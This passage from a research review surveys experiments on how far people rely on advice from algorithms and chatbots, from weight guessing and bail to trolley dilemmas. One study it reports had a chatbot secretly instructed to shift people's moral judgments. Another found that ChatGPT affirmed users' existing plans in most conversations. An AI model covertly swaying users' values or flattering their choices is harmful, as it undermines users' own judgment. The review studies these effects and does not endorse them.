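Reliance can also vary within a single kind of task. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft-identification experiment, people were about 3.4 percentage points more likely to change their answer in the harder rounds. Those rounds hid one of the identifying features completely, so people were less able to work out the answer or check the advice. These rounds always came after the easier ones, so tiredness may also have contributed.

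Suppose a researcher found that people follow a machine's advice more often on tax questions than on moral dilemmas. Participants might think machines understand tax better than morality, but the difference could also appear without that belief if most of them found the tax questions harder. To separate these explanations, the researcher would need to use tax questions and dilemmas that people find equally difficult, or vary difficulty within each subject.

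The adviser's record can mislead in the same way. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied the number of errors people saw separately from the difficulty of the tasks on which the errors occurred. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

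People bid an average of $0.27 to use AI after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered their stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones, but the bids did not differ significantly, averaging $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones.

Difficulty may still affect reliance. Anthis and colleagues varied where the tool failed, whereas Horowitz and Kahn varied how hard the task was for the person receiving advice. Bidding for a tool also differs from accepting a particular answer. But the experiment shows that the errors people have seen can reduce their willingness to use the same tool for the same kind of work by more than a fifth. If an AI system makes more visible mistakes in legal research than in arithmetic, people may rely on it less in law for that reason alone.

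The bids also differed less than the tool's record would justify. A chance to use the tool would be worth $0.45 on average if it kept succeeding 90% of the time and $0.25 if it succeeded 50% of the time, a difference of 20 cents, but the bids differed by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected to do worse than the demonstration. Even so, those who had seen the more reliable tool seem to have undervalued it more, bidding far below its apparent value, while those who had seen the less reliable one bid close to its apparent value.

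## Experiments that compare kinds of task directly

The flight task and the aircraft pictures differed in too many ways to show how the kind of decision affects reliance. Several researchers have used one procedure for two or more kinds of task, which removes many of those differences, but their results still conflict. Some measured which adviser people preferred, while others measured how much people changed their answers after receiving advice. They also compared the machine with different human advisers, from an expert to a crowd of strangers.

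### Dating advice and financial advice

The common claim that people accept algorithms for objective tasks and avoid them for subjective ones comes largely from marketing research. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarise six of their experiments, with more than 56,000 participants in total. They call a task objective if it involves measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and rests on opinion or intuition. Participants saw data analysis and giving directions as very objective, and thought algorithms were better than human experts at such tasks. They thought human experts were better at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners.

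These ratings do not show that objectivity is the reason. Castelo and colleagues also found that people rely more on algorithms they already know and less on algorithms when the stakes are high. Familiarity and stakes could explain the difference too, since most people had followed directions from a phone by 2019, and a wrong turn does less harm than a bad relationship.

The researchers also tested behaviour, with four Facebook advertisements that offered dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating, 2.1% of people who saw the advertisement for the human adviser clicked on it, compared with 0.5% for the algorithm. For finance, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%.

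The people who saw the advertisements were making a real choice, so the result is more persuasive than answers to a questionnaire. But a click shows interest in an adviser, not use of its advice, and about 98% of people ignored even the most popular advertisement. Facebook also decides who sees an advertisement partly by predicting who will respond, so the four audiences may have differed. Some people may also find a human matchmaker more appealing, whatever they think of the advice.

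Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes another advertising study, in which both advertisements offered dating advice from an algorithm. One added that, according to studies, quantifiable data are the best basis for choosing whom to date, and more people clicked on it. Castelo and colleagues conclude that marketers can increase the use of algorithms by making a task seem more objective. However, the added sentence also claimed that the method works, and a claim like that might help sell any product.

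A laboratory experiment held the task constant and varied its description. Participants received an algorithm's prediction of a stock index's future value after reading either that stock prices depend on numerical indicators or that feelings and intuition drive them. Among participants who had read nothing about algorithms having human-like abilities, average reliance (apparently measured as weight of advice) was 0.41 under the objective description and 0.22 under the subjective one. Among those who had read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions, the averages were 0.40 and 0.36, and the description had no reliable effect.

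The index would reach the same value under either description, and neither description made the forecast easier to check. The result therefore supports the theory that reliance depends on what people think machines are good at, including the belief that machines lack intuition. It is weaker evidence of a bias against machines, because someone who learns that feelings drive the market has a reason to doubt any forecast, including a human analyst's, and the reported averages cover only the algorithm.

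### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In one experiment, they gave all participants the same numerical advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both labels were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers and averaging is a simple algorithm.

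In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. In another, 215 people forecast the positions of ten songs in the next Billboard chart, and the averages were 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for people. In the third, on romantic attraction, 286 people read a description of a woman called Julia or a man called Mike, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find the date and how much they would enjoy having dinner together. The averages were 0.38 for the algorithm and 0.26 for people.

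Logg and colleagues describe attraction as the most subjective domain they could think of, but participants preferred the algorithm nearly as strongly there as when guessing weights. They also asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a professional society for the study of judgment, to predict the result. On average, the researchers expected participants to give the algorithm 14 percentage points less weight than the human advisers, but participants gave it about 11 points more.

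None of these tasks involved participants' own taste. A song's chart position depends on many people's tastes, but anyone can look it up a week later. In the attraction task, participants forecast one other person's taste. Julia and Mike also seem to be invented, since their descriptions differed only in the pronouns, so the forecasts could not be checked against a real opinion. Predicting whom a stranger would like is quite different from deciding whom to date. For choices that depend on a person's own taste, Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes. The results from Logg and colleagues' own tasks therefore do not contradict the findings from the dating advertisements.

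The human adviser also differed. Castelo and colleagues' ratings compared algorithms with human experts, whereas the human advice in Logg and colleagues' experiments came from anonymous participants in earlier studies. Someone could reasonably prefer an algorithm to 48 strangers but still prefer a matchmaker to an algorithm.

Two further experiments measured people's choice of adviser. When 52 participants in the weight task could choose between advice from an algorithm and from another participant, 39 of them (75%) chose the algorithm. In the other, participants had to rank a US state by its number of airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Before making an estimate, they chose whose answer would determine the bonus. The algorithm was the choice of 88% of those who could otherwise use another participant's answer, but of only 66% of those who could otherwise use their own. (The researchers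 had described the algorithm as a sophisticated model built by thoughtful analysts, which probably raised both figures.)

People's confidence in their own judgment therefore explains some of their apparent distrust of machines. This could matter more in value-laden decisions, because a juror who overrates her sense of fairness can't check it against data the way someone ranking states by air traffic can check her ranking.

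Expertise also weakened the preference. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals on the weight task and three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, which made them less accurate than the online participants when the advice came from an algorithm. All four questions had factual answers, so the experiment does not show whether professionals would resist advice on questions of value. But the result is a reason not to assume that judges would behave like online participants.

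### Counting people and setting bail

Bogert (2021), in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms as Tasks Become More Difficult*, used similar methods to study counting people in photographs, writing captions and setting bail. Participants read that the advice came from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 examples or a crowd of 5,000 people, and only this label differed. Bogert recruited all participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, but ran a separate experiment for each task. He did not randomly assign people to tasks, so the comparison between tasks is weaker than the comparison between advisers.

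In the main counting experiment, all the advice was the true number. The label "algorithm" raised the weight people gave advice by 0.108 on easy photographs and by a further 0.036 on hard ones. Difficulty had a larger effect than the label, raising the weight by about 0.15. In a later counting experiment, Bogert doubled the true number in half of the advice. Participants gave the inflated figures about 11 percentage points less weight than the correct ones when the advice came from the crowd, and 14 points less when it came from the algorithm. They could evidently detect some of the bad advice by looking at the photograph again.

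In the caption task, 419 people described landscapes or wrote jokes for cartoons, then saw a suggested caption. They could keep their own caption, adjust it, write a new one or adopt the suggestion. They relied on advice much less than in the other tasks, and the label made no significant difference. Bogert wrote the landscape suggestions himself, but the cartoon suggestions had all won a caption contest in *The New Yorker*, so poor advice cannot easily explain people's reluctance to use the cartoon captions. People may prefer their own jokes, and choosing among four options is only roughly comparable to moving between two numbers.

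The bail experiment comes closest to a value-laden decision. Bogert describes setting bail as weighing the public's interest in safety against the interests of a suspect who is presumed innocent. He listened to real hearings in a large US city and wrote summaries that gave the alleged crime, the criminal history and anything the defence had said. The 353 participants set bail, saw a recommendation and could then revise the amount. The label "algorithm" raised the weight of advice by only 0.029, which is not significantly different from zero.

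Bogert concludes that the type of task matters, because the algorithm had an advantage in counting but not in bail. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The two effects differ by 0.079, and by a rough calculation from their margins of error, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time. In his combined analysis, the algorithm's advantage was significantly larger in counting than in captions, but the analysis did not directly compare counting with bail.

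People took the algorithm's advice into account even when they showed no preference for it. In bail cases described as easy, participants moved about 48% of the way toward a recommendation labelled as the crowd's and 50% of the way toward one labelled as the algorithm's.

| Task | Weight given to algorithm | Weight given to people | What could settle the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight (Logg and colleagues) | 0.45 | 0.30 | The measured weight |
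| Forecasting a song's rank (Logg and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.21 | The next chart |
| Forecasting attraction (Logg and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.26 | The other person's opinion, if that person existed |
| Setting bail (Bogert) | 0.50 | 0.48 | No agreed fact |

Participants gave the algorithm the most weight when setting bail, the only value-laden task in the table, although comparisons between these experiments are loose. Bogert's instructions may have inflated that weight, because the recommendation named a "correct" amount and participants had to "incorporate the advice". Lay people also have little idea of what bail normally costs, so they may take any number as a guide.

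Bogert also tried to vary how difficult the bail decisions were, but in pilot tests, neither a sample amount nor numerical risk ratings consistently made the cases seem easier. He eventually told participants, falsely, that a judge had found a case easy or hard. They spent about 31% longer on the supposedly hard cases but gave advice no more weight. Three bail judges told him that they found all such decisions about equally difficult. Researchers who want to separate a decision's difficulty from its moral content will probably have the same problem.

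### Open and hidden recommendations

Agudo and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, studied choices that depend on the participant's own preferences. Participants took a sham personality test and all received the same vague report, which most found at least moderately accurate. They then saw photographs of eight fictional people and rated, from 1 to 9, how willing they would be to vote for each person or send them a dating message. The researchers recommended four of the people either openly, with a badge on the photograph claiming more than 90% compatibility with the participant, or covertly, by showing their faces several times beforehand, because people tend to like what is familiar.

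Agudo and Matute found that an algorithm's open recommendation clearly influenced voting in an experiment with 441 people. In another with 218 people, a hidden recommendation raised candidates' average rating only from 4.34 to 4.45, which was not significant. For dating, the hidden recommendation had a significant effect and the open one did not. They then tested both kinds of recommendation in both contexts, with 400 people, and found the same pattern. They speculate that people accept an algorithm's open advice on politics because political decisions seem more objective than dating decisions.

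But the open recommendation probably did influence dating choices. In the first dating experiment, the open and hidden recommendations both had a standardised effect of 0.24, but only the effect of the hidden one was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons. Without that adjustment, the effect of the open recommendation would also have been significant, both in that experiment and in the final one. The final experiment does support a larger effect of the open recommendation on voting than on dating, with standardised effects of 0.49 and 0.21.

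| Standardised effect in the final experiment | Voting | Dating |
|---|---|---|
| Open recommendation | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Hidden recommendation | 0.26 | 0.41 |

Only the open recommendations involved reliance, because making a face familiar is not giving advice. There was no human adviser for comparison, so the weaker effect on dating may reflect resistance to anyone's advice about whom to like. Choosing between unknown politicians by their photographs is also probably no more objective than choosing a date that way. A simpler explanation is that people react strongly to faces when they think about dating and hardly at all when they think about voting, so a badge can influence the vote more.

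### Studies since chatbots became common

Castelo and colleagues did their research before most people had talked to a chatbot. In their stock experiment, reading that algorithms can make art and understand emotions removed most of the gap between the two descriptions. Many people have since seen software write poems or discuss feelings, so the gap may already have narrowed.

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports an experiment that fits this possibility. In March 2025, about 350 people in the UK each judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct, earning £0.50 for each accurate judgment. Some saw objective questions with a mathematical answer, and others saw subjective questions that called for judgment about policy or uncertain outcomes. Participants learned that the answers came from economists or from AI chatbots, or learned nothing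 about the source, but the answers were the same in each case.

The experiment tests a model with two possible sources of aversion. People may believe that machines are less able, or they may dislike relying on machines however able they are. The model can be written as the handicap that a machine's answer faces compared with an identical human answer:

handicap = w × (believed human ability − believed machine ability) + extra dislike of using a machine

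The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and it shrinks as reading the answer becomes more informative about its quality. Suppose an evaluator thinks economists are on average 10 points better than chatbots in quality, and her dislike of using a chatbot adds 2 points to the handicap. If reading the answer is as informative as her prior expectations, w is 1/2 and the handicap is 5 + 2 = 7 points. If reading it is nine times as informative, w is 1/10 and the handicap is 1 + 2 = 3 points. If she can verify the answer completely, w is 0 and the handicap is just the 2 points from her dislike.

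The model therefore connects two of the theories of reliance, because beliefs about machines matter most where users cannot check the advice. It predicts that aversion caused by such beliefs will be stronger for subjective questions. Antoniou found no significant aversion for either kind of question, and no significant difference between the two. People may have thought chatbots and economists equally able, or they may have thought one more able but disliked it enough to cancel the effect.

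The experiment does not rule out a modest aversion. Antoniou tested whether the two sources were practically equivalent only for the objective questions, and counted them as equivalent if their scores differed by less than 1.5 points on a scale from −5 to 5. Changing one verdict from "incorrect" to "correct" moves the score by 2 points, so the sources could differ by up to three quarters of an answer out of five and still count as equivalent. The subjective questions were also not matters of value, because each had an answer on which at least 70% of academic economists agreed, and the payments depended on that answer.

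Antoniou also found that participants accepted significantly more of the subjective answers than of the objective ones, although three of the five answers in each set were correct. This result may be more relevant to over-reliance. One would expect it if people tend to accept answers they cannot check, whoever wrote them. But the two sets contained different questions, so the subjective answers may just have sounded more plausible.

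Antoniou also cites a 2024 study by Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen that found little evidence of aversion in either finance or dating, the two fields in the Facebook advertisements. The original contrast is often cited, but this finding makes it less certain, at least as a description of people today.

In *Drivers of trust in AI across the domains of finance, law, and healthcare* (2026), Ploug and colleagues surveyed three representative samples of about 300 Danish adults. Each sample considered one decision: whether to grant a home loan, whether someone was guilty of assault, or whether a patient had skin cancer. The researchers chose decisions of roughly equal importance, so differences in stakes should not explain the results. Respondents made six choices, each time picking the system they would trust most from three AI systems with different combinations of features. This method,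 conjoint analysis, shows how much each feature matters without asking about it directly.

Respondents cared most about a professional having responsibility for the final decision in the loan and assault cases, and about the system's precision in the skin cancer case. This division only loosely matches the one between well-defined and value-laden decisions, because a bank can eventually see whether a borrower repays, and whether someone committed an assault is partly a question of fact. Respondents may instead want a responsible person wherever an institution can refuse them something or punish them. They also had to choose one of the three systems and received no advice, so the study measures what people want from a system that affects them, not how they would use it.

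Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) compared two fields by having people watch an expert at work, sometimes with an AI system that could correct mistakes. They combined a new experiment on an ultrasound scan with earlier data on academic advising, with 323 participants in total. In both fields, people thought less of the expert after a mistake, even if it was corrected, and the size of this effect did not differ systematically between the fields. How the AI became involved mattered more in medicine, where people rated the technician's expertise higher when the AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician asked it for help or worked without it. Both tasks had a technically correct result, so the study compares professional settings more than kinds of decision.

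### Asking for advice and using it

These studies measured at least three things, namely which adviser people say they prefer, which one they choose, and how much they change their answer after getting advice. The evidence of aversion comes mainly from stated preferences and choices. Most of the evidence that advice strongly influences people comes from experiments that gave them advice they hadn't asked for.

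This fits the idea that doubts about machines mainly stop people from asking for advice. The few people who click on an advertisement for an algorithm's dating advice probably think better of algorithms than those who scroll past, and they may follow that advice closely.

Both results could hold at once if the algorithm has more influence on each person who consults it but much less influence overall, because fewer people consult it. As a rough calculation, suppose 10,000 people see each of the two dating advertisements, and those who click then give the advice the weights that Logg and colleagues found for attraction. The human adviser attracts 210 people, who each move 26% of the way toward the advice, while the algorithm attracts 50, who each move 38%. The total movement is equivalent to about 55 people fully adopting the human's advice and 19 fully adopting the algorithm's.

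That order would change if people did not choose their adviser. An employer may build a recommendation into a form that staff must complete, or a court may attach a risk score to every file. Everyone then sees the advice, so stated preferences and click rates are poor guides to reliance. Experiments that show participants advice without asking whether they want it are closer to these conditions, although participants seldom have more at stake than a small bonus.

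People may also avoid a machine without doubting its advice. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, treat handing a decision to an algorithm as giving up control in exchange for a better outcome. Someone who enjoys choosing films, or who thinks choosing a partner is part of the relationship, might decline excellent advice for that reason. People give up less control when a machine advises them and leaves the final choice to them, so they might accept its advice but refuse to let it decide.

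To settle the matter, an experiment would need to record which adviser each participant wanted, assign advisers at random, and then measure how far that person moved toward the advice. It would also need to include well-defined and value-laden decisions of similar difficulty. Logg and colleagues did part of this by letting some participants choose an adviser and assigning one to the rest, but the only task was guessing a man's weight.

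### Why few of the tasks are moral

Most of the subjective tasks in these experiments concern taste or other people's preferences. One reason is that Castelo and colleagues define a task as subjective if it depends on opinion or intuition, which covers both recommending a film and deciding whether to punish someone. Marketing researchers tend to study the first kind because companies sell film recommendations and dating services.

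The methods also suit questions with factual answers best. Researchers like to pay participants for accuracy so that they take the task seriously, but this is impossible when a question has no agreed answer. Antoniou needed a consensus among economists to calculate the payments. The weight-of-advice measure requires numerical answers, so it works for forecasts and bail amounts but not for a question such as whether to break a promise.

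Even the tasks with moral subjects involve less moral judgment than those subjects suggest. Agudo and Matute left out the candidates' parties and policies so that these would not obscure the algorithm's influence, but this also removed most of what makes voting a choice about values. Respondents in Ploug and colleagues' study did not decide whether anyone was guilty. Only Bogert's participants weighed one person's liberty against other people's safety, though the suspects they judged would never learn the result.

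Bogert raises the possibility that concern about appearances may also separate moral decisions from matters of taste. A person who lets an algorithm set a suspect's bail might seem callous, whereas nobody seems callous for letting one count a crowd. Participants could therefore resist an algorithm's moral advice even if they thought it sound. Bogert did not measure this concern, and a preference for human dating advice cannot reveal it, because choosing between a matchmaker and an algorithm carries little risk of seeming heartless.

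## Experiments on advice about moral choices

When researchers have given people moral advice and recorded their judgments, advice from a machine has usually had about as much influence as advice from a person, though the influence of both differs greatly between experiments. People who doubt that machines can judge moral questions would be expected to resist their advice, but most of the evidence for such resistance comes from asking people who ought to make a decision.

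### Machines that make moral decisions

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of attitudes toward machines that make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants were averse to them, even when the decisions turned out well, partly because they thought that machines could neither fully think nor feel. In the last three studies, the researchers tried to reduce the aversion by limiting the machine to an advisory role, or by making it seem more expert or more capable of experience. Some of these changes showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

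Most other work from the period had similar results. Gogoll and Uhl found in 2018 that people would rather delegate moral decisions to a human than to a machine, and wanted others to do the same. *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines*, a 2020 essay, discusses one exception, Laakasuo's finding that people may consider it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey out of respect for a patient's autonomy.

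People also have doubts about machines as advisers. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett report four studies with 2,604 participants. Participants expected artificial advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, and they distrusted utilitarian advisers. A utilitarian judges an act by its consequences for everyone's welfare, while a deontologist holds that some acts are wrong even if they do more good than harm. People may still follow advice from an adviser they distrust.

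### A friend or a stranger

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, tested whether people follow advice about moral choices. They recruited 2,017 US residents for three online experiments and analysed the answers of the 1,593 who passed a comprehension question. Each participant imagined one of three choices: a recruiter hiring a friend or a better-qualified stranger, a prosecutor raiding a firm run by a friend or one run by a stranger, or a health official giving a friend or a stranger a place on a kidney waiting list. An adviser told them either that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable or that it was unacceptable, with the advice assigned at random. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they would favour the stranger.

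In the first experiment, the adviser was either an impartial person or an algorithm modelled on the judgments of impartial people. Opposite advice from the person produced ratings 16.0 points apart (roughly 0.5 standard deviations), compared with 12.8 points (roughly 0.4) for the algorithm. The difference between the advisers was not significant, but the experiment was too small to show that they were equally influential. The algorithm's influence could have been between 13 points weaker and 7 points stronger than the person's, based on a rough calculation from the reported errors.

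In the second experiment, participants read that the basis of the algorithm's advice was unknown, and the advice still shifted their ratings by 11.0 points. In the third, they read that the algorithm imitated the judgments of convicted criminals. Its advice continued to influence them, whereas advice from a human convict had no significant effect.

The contrast between the convict and the algorithm is striking, but the evidence for it is not very strong. Krügel and colleagues ran all the algorithm conditions before the human ones, so they did not randomly assign participants to a human or an algorithmic adviser. Participants also knew that the algorithm was meant to tell people what was ethically acceptable, and may have assumed that someone had made sure it could do so.

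*AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (2023), a seminar presentation by the same researchers that drew on these experiments, called the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea". That seems too strong, given the results of the first experiment, in which 34% of participants leaned toward the friend when the algorithm's advice permitted it and 20% when it did not. Unless many people did the opposite of what the adviser recommended, about 86% would have made the same choice whichever advice they received.

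### ChatGPT and the footbridge

The group found much larger effects with ChatGPT. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone kills a stranger by pushing him off a bridge into its path. Most people think pushing him is wrong. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) showed 1,269 people an exchange in which ChatGPT had advised for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Some participants read ChatGPT's recommendation and its argument, and others read only the recommendation. The researchers attributed the text to ChatGPT for some participants and to a "moral advisor" for others.

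| Adviser | Thought pushing was right after advice to push | Thought pushing was right after advice not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The results with an argument closely match those of the group's 2023 study, in which the figures were 63% and 25% for ChatGPT and 72% and 17% for the moral adviser. Regardless of the adviser, the judgments of at least 43% of people depended on which advice they read.

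Such advice probably has less influence in ordinary use. The researchers excluded people who had paid too little attention to identify the adviser and the advice afterwards. ChatGPT had also given this advice in December 2022, soon after its release. By the time the researchers wrote their paper, it recognised the dilemma and declined to take a side.

Participants found the advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but they were no more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people use advice as an easy way out of a moral dilemma and justify doing so afterwards. Among those who followed advice with an argument, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated their adviser's moral authority lower than those who thought it came from the moral adviser (2.79 versus 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6). But they rated the same text as more plausible (4.31 versus 3.79), perhaps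 to make up for the adviser's lack of authority.

A simpler explanation is that people judge a chatbot's advice against lower expectations. Even the bare recommendation came with some reason, because the question it answered was about sacrificing one person to save five, and that difference in numbers is the main argument for pushing.

### Advice against a first judgment

These participants gave no judgment before reading the advice, so nobody can tell which of them changed their minds. Wolff's doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), tested advice given both before and after people had decided.

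In the first of four studies, 1,168 people, mostly students, faced nine dilemmas. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but some participants thought it came from a human moral expert, and a control group received none. Deontological advice multiplied the odds of a deontological choice by 1.75 with the AI label and by 1.78 with the human one. From the baseline of about 42% in Wolff's statistical model, either increase brings the probability of a deontological choice to about 56%. Utilitarian advice had no significant effect under either label, so distrust of utilitarian machines cannot explain the result.

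Participants' choices matched the advice 54.8% of the time when it was labelled as AI advice and 54.1% when it was labelled as human advice. Wolff randomised which option the adviser recommended, so choices would have matched about half the time even if everyone had ignored the advice.

Three of the nine dilemmas were non-moral, such as whether to take a train or a bus, so the study also compared the two kinds of decision directly. People followed advice about equally often on both. This is only weak evidence that the kind of decision makes no difference, because the advice had little effect on either. Wolff also had to drop one non-moral dilemma because more than 90% of participants gave the same answer.

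In the fourth study, participants decided first and then received advice. When the advice opposed their choice, they adopted it in 13.1% of cases if it came from an AI and 16.7% if it came from a human, which is not a significant difference. They were more willing to accept altruistic advice (24.5% from the AI and 34.6% from the human) than egoistic advice (about 11% from either). Each altruistic figure is based on only about 50 cases, so people may still prefer a human adviser for altruistic advice. In the footbridge dilemma, only 5 of the 103 people who first refused to push the stranger changed their minds when advised to push. Krügel's participants had no earlier answer to defend, which may be why advice to push influenced them so much more.

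Wolff also reports that participants' ratings moved strongly toward the advice, but the comparison cannot show this. It includes only people whose advice opposed their first choice, so everyone who received utilitarian advice had first given a deontological answer, and vice versa. The two groups would have given different ratings even without advice.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) found far more reversals. They presented the footbridge and switch dilemmas to 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. In the switch dilemma, pulling a switch diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. Participants rated the sacrifice on a six-point scale from definitely inappropriate to definitely appropriate. They then watched a video of ChatGPT writing a case against their judgment from five perspectives, read the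 case aloud and rated the sacrifice again.

| Reversed their judgment | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 23% | 32% |
| Older adults | 39% | 41% |
| Everyone | 32% | 37% |

The age difference in reversals fell just short of statistical significance. Unfamiliarity with such chatbots could also explain it, since only 12% of the older adults had used one before, compared with 84% of the younger adults. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who reversed their judgment scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who did not.

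The experiment had no comparison groups that received the counterargument from a person or answered twice without a counterargument, so the percentages do not show how many reversals the chatbot caused. An experimenter reminded participants of their first answer before showing them the case against it, which may have pressured them to reconsider. Even a one-point move across the middle of the scale counted as a reversal.

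Neither trust in AI nor experience with chatbots predicted who reversed their first answer. In both dilemmas, people who had found the choice difficult were more likely to reverse, and in the switch dilemma, so were people with less confidence in their first answer. These results support the view that advice offers relief from a hard choice, and give little support to the view that reliance depends on what people think of machines.

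### Longer conversations

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from the language model GPT-4o, one arguing from duty and the other from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks later, they judged all 20 alone again.

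The researchers scored deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten it does not, so both theories reject it. The standard formulas for this method are:

utilitarian score = share of acts rejected when the theories agree − share rejected when they conflict

deontological score = share rejected when they conflict ÷ (1 − utilitarian score)

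Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten acts when the theories agree and five of the ten when they conflict. Their utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and their deontological score is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83.

Each chatbot raised the score for its own theory and left the other score roughly unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues infer that participants had internalised the arguments and were not just going along with the chatbot. This is plausible because participants took the last test without the chatbot, but they were judging the same 20 dilemmas and may have remembered their previous answers.

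A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the effect extended to people's views on 11 proposed policies, on subjects such as gun restrictions and assisted dying. People who talked to the duty-based chatbot had higher deontological scores, and higher scores were associated with less support for nearly all of the policies. The consequence-based chatbot had no comparable effect. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot but not the scores, so people with high deontological scores may have disliked the policies for other reasons.

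Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied a chatbot that was more of a persuader than an adviser. Fifty-three people rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to argue for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings of the acts for which it argued for leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly.

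Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people answer again, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction, so drift could explain the change in ratings. The comparison acts are a poor check on this because they started near the middle, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so people may be poor judges of how much a conversation has influenced them.

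Discussing a donation with a chatbot or another person had no detectable effect on how much people gave in an experiment with real money. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who first discussed it with ChatGPT gave an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 for those without advice, and none of these differences was significant. Contrary to algorithm aversion, participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

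The chatbot rarely opposed what people planned to do, so the experiment does not show that people resist a machine's moral advice. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it named a sum in conversation, it suggested an average of only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers. The results also do not rule out a moderate effect, since by a rough calculation, talking to the chatbot could have lowered donations by up to about £10 compared with no advice.

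Other experiments with real incentives have had mixed results on whether the source of advice matters. Maier and colleagues cite Leib and colleagues, who found that advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from an AI or a human. They also cite Babin and Chauhan, who found that people behaved more generously in economic games after advice from a human than after advice from an AI.

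### Why people can reject a machine's decisions and follow its advice

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 participants which of three AI advisers, if any, they would consult on six hypothetical tasks, and which, if any, they would allow to act for them. The tasks included screening job candidates and handling a conflict with someone close. Participants refused all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting and 38% of choices about acting. Nobody received advice on the tasks, so the figures measure willingness, not reliance. Still, they show that many people who would reject a machine as a decision-maker would accept it as an adviser.

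People who are averse to machines making moral decisions may still be influenced by a machine's moral advice, partly because they keep more control when it only advises them. Their aversion is also relative to a human judge, so a machine's advice may still sway them, especially when no human is offering any. And people who say who ought to make moral decisions are usually considering the matter from a distance, whereas participants in a dilemma face a hard choice and may welcome help.

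An institution might respond to public aversion by keeping a person in charge and limiting the machine to recommendations. That would address the objection of Bigman and Gray's participants, but the machine could still have considerable influence on the decisions.

### Deference, persuasion and indifference

Most of these results cannot count as over-reliance, because the dilemmas have no agreed right answer. The term comes closer to fitting some choices between a friend and a stranger. For example, a prosecutor who spares a friend's firm because an algorithm rated this acceptable has probably followed bad advice, since professional rules would usually require her to leave the decision to someone else.

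Depending on advice can be a problem even when a question has no right answer. If chance decides which of two messages someone reads, and they would approve of pushing the stranger after reading one but condemn it after reading the other, their answer does not express a settled view.

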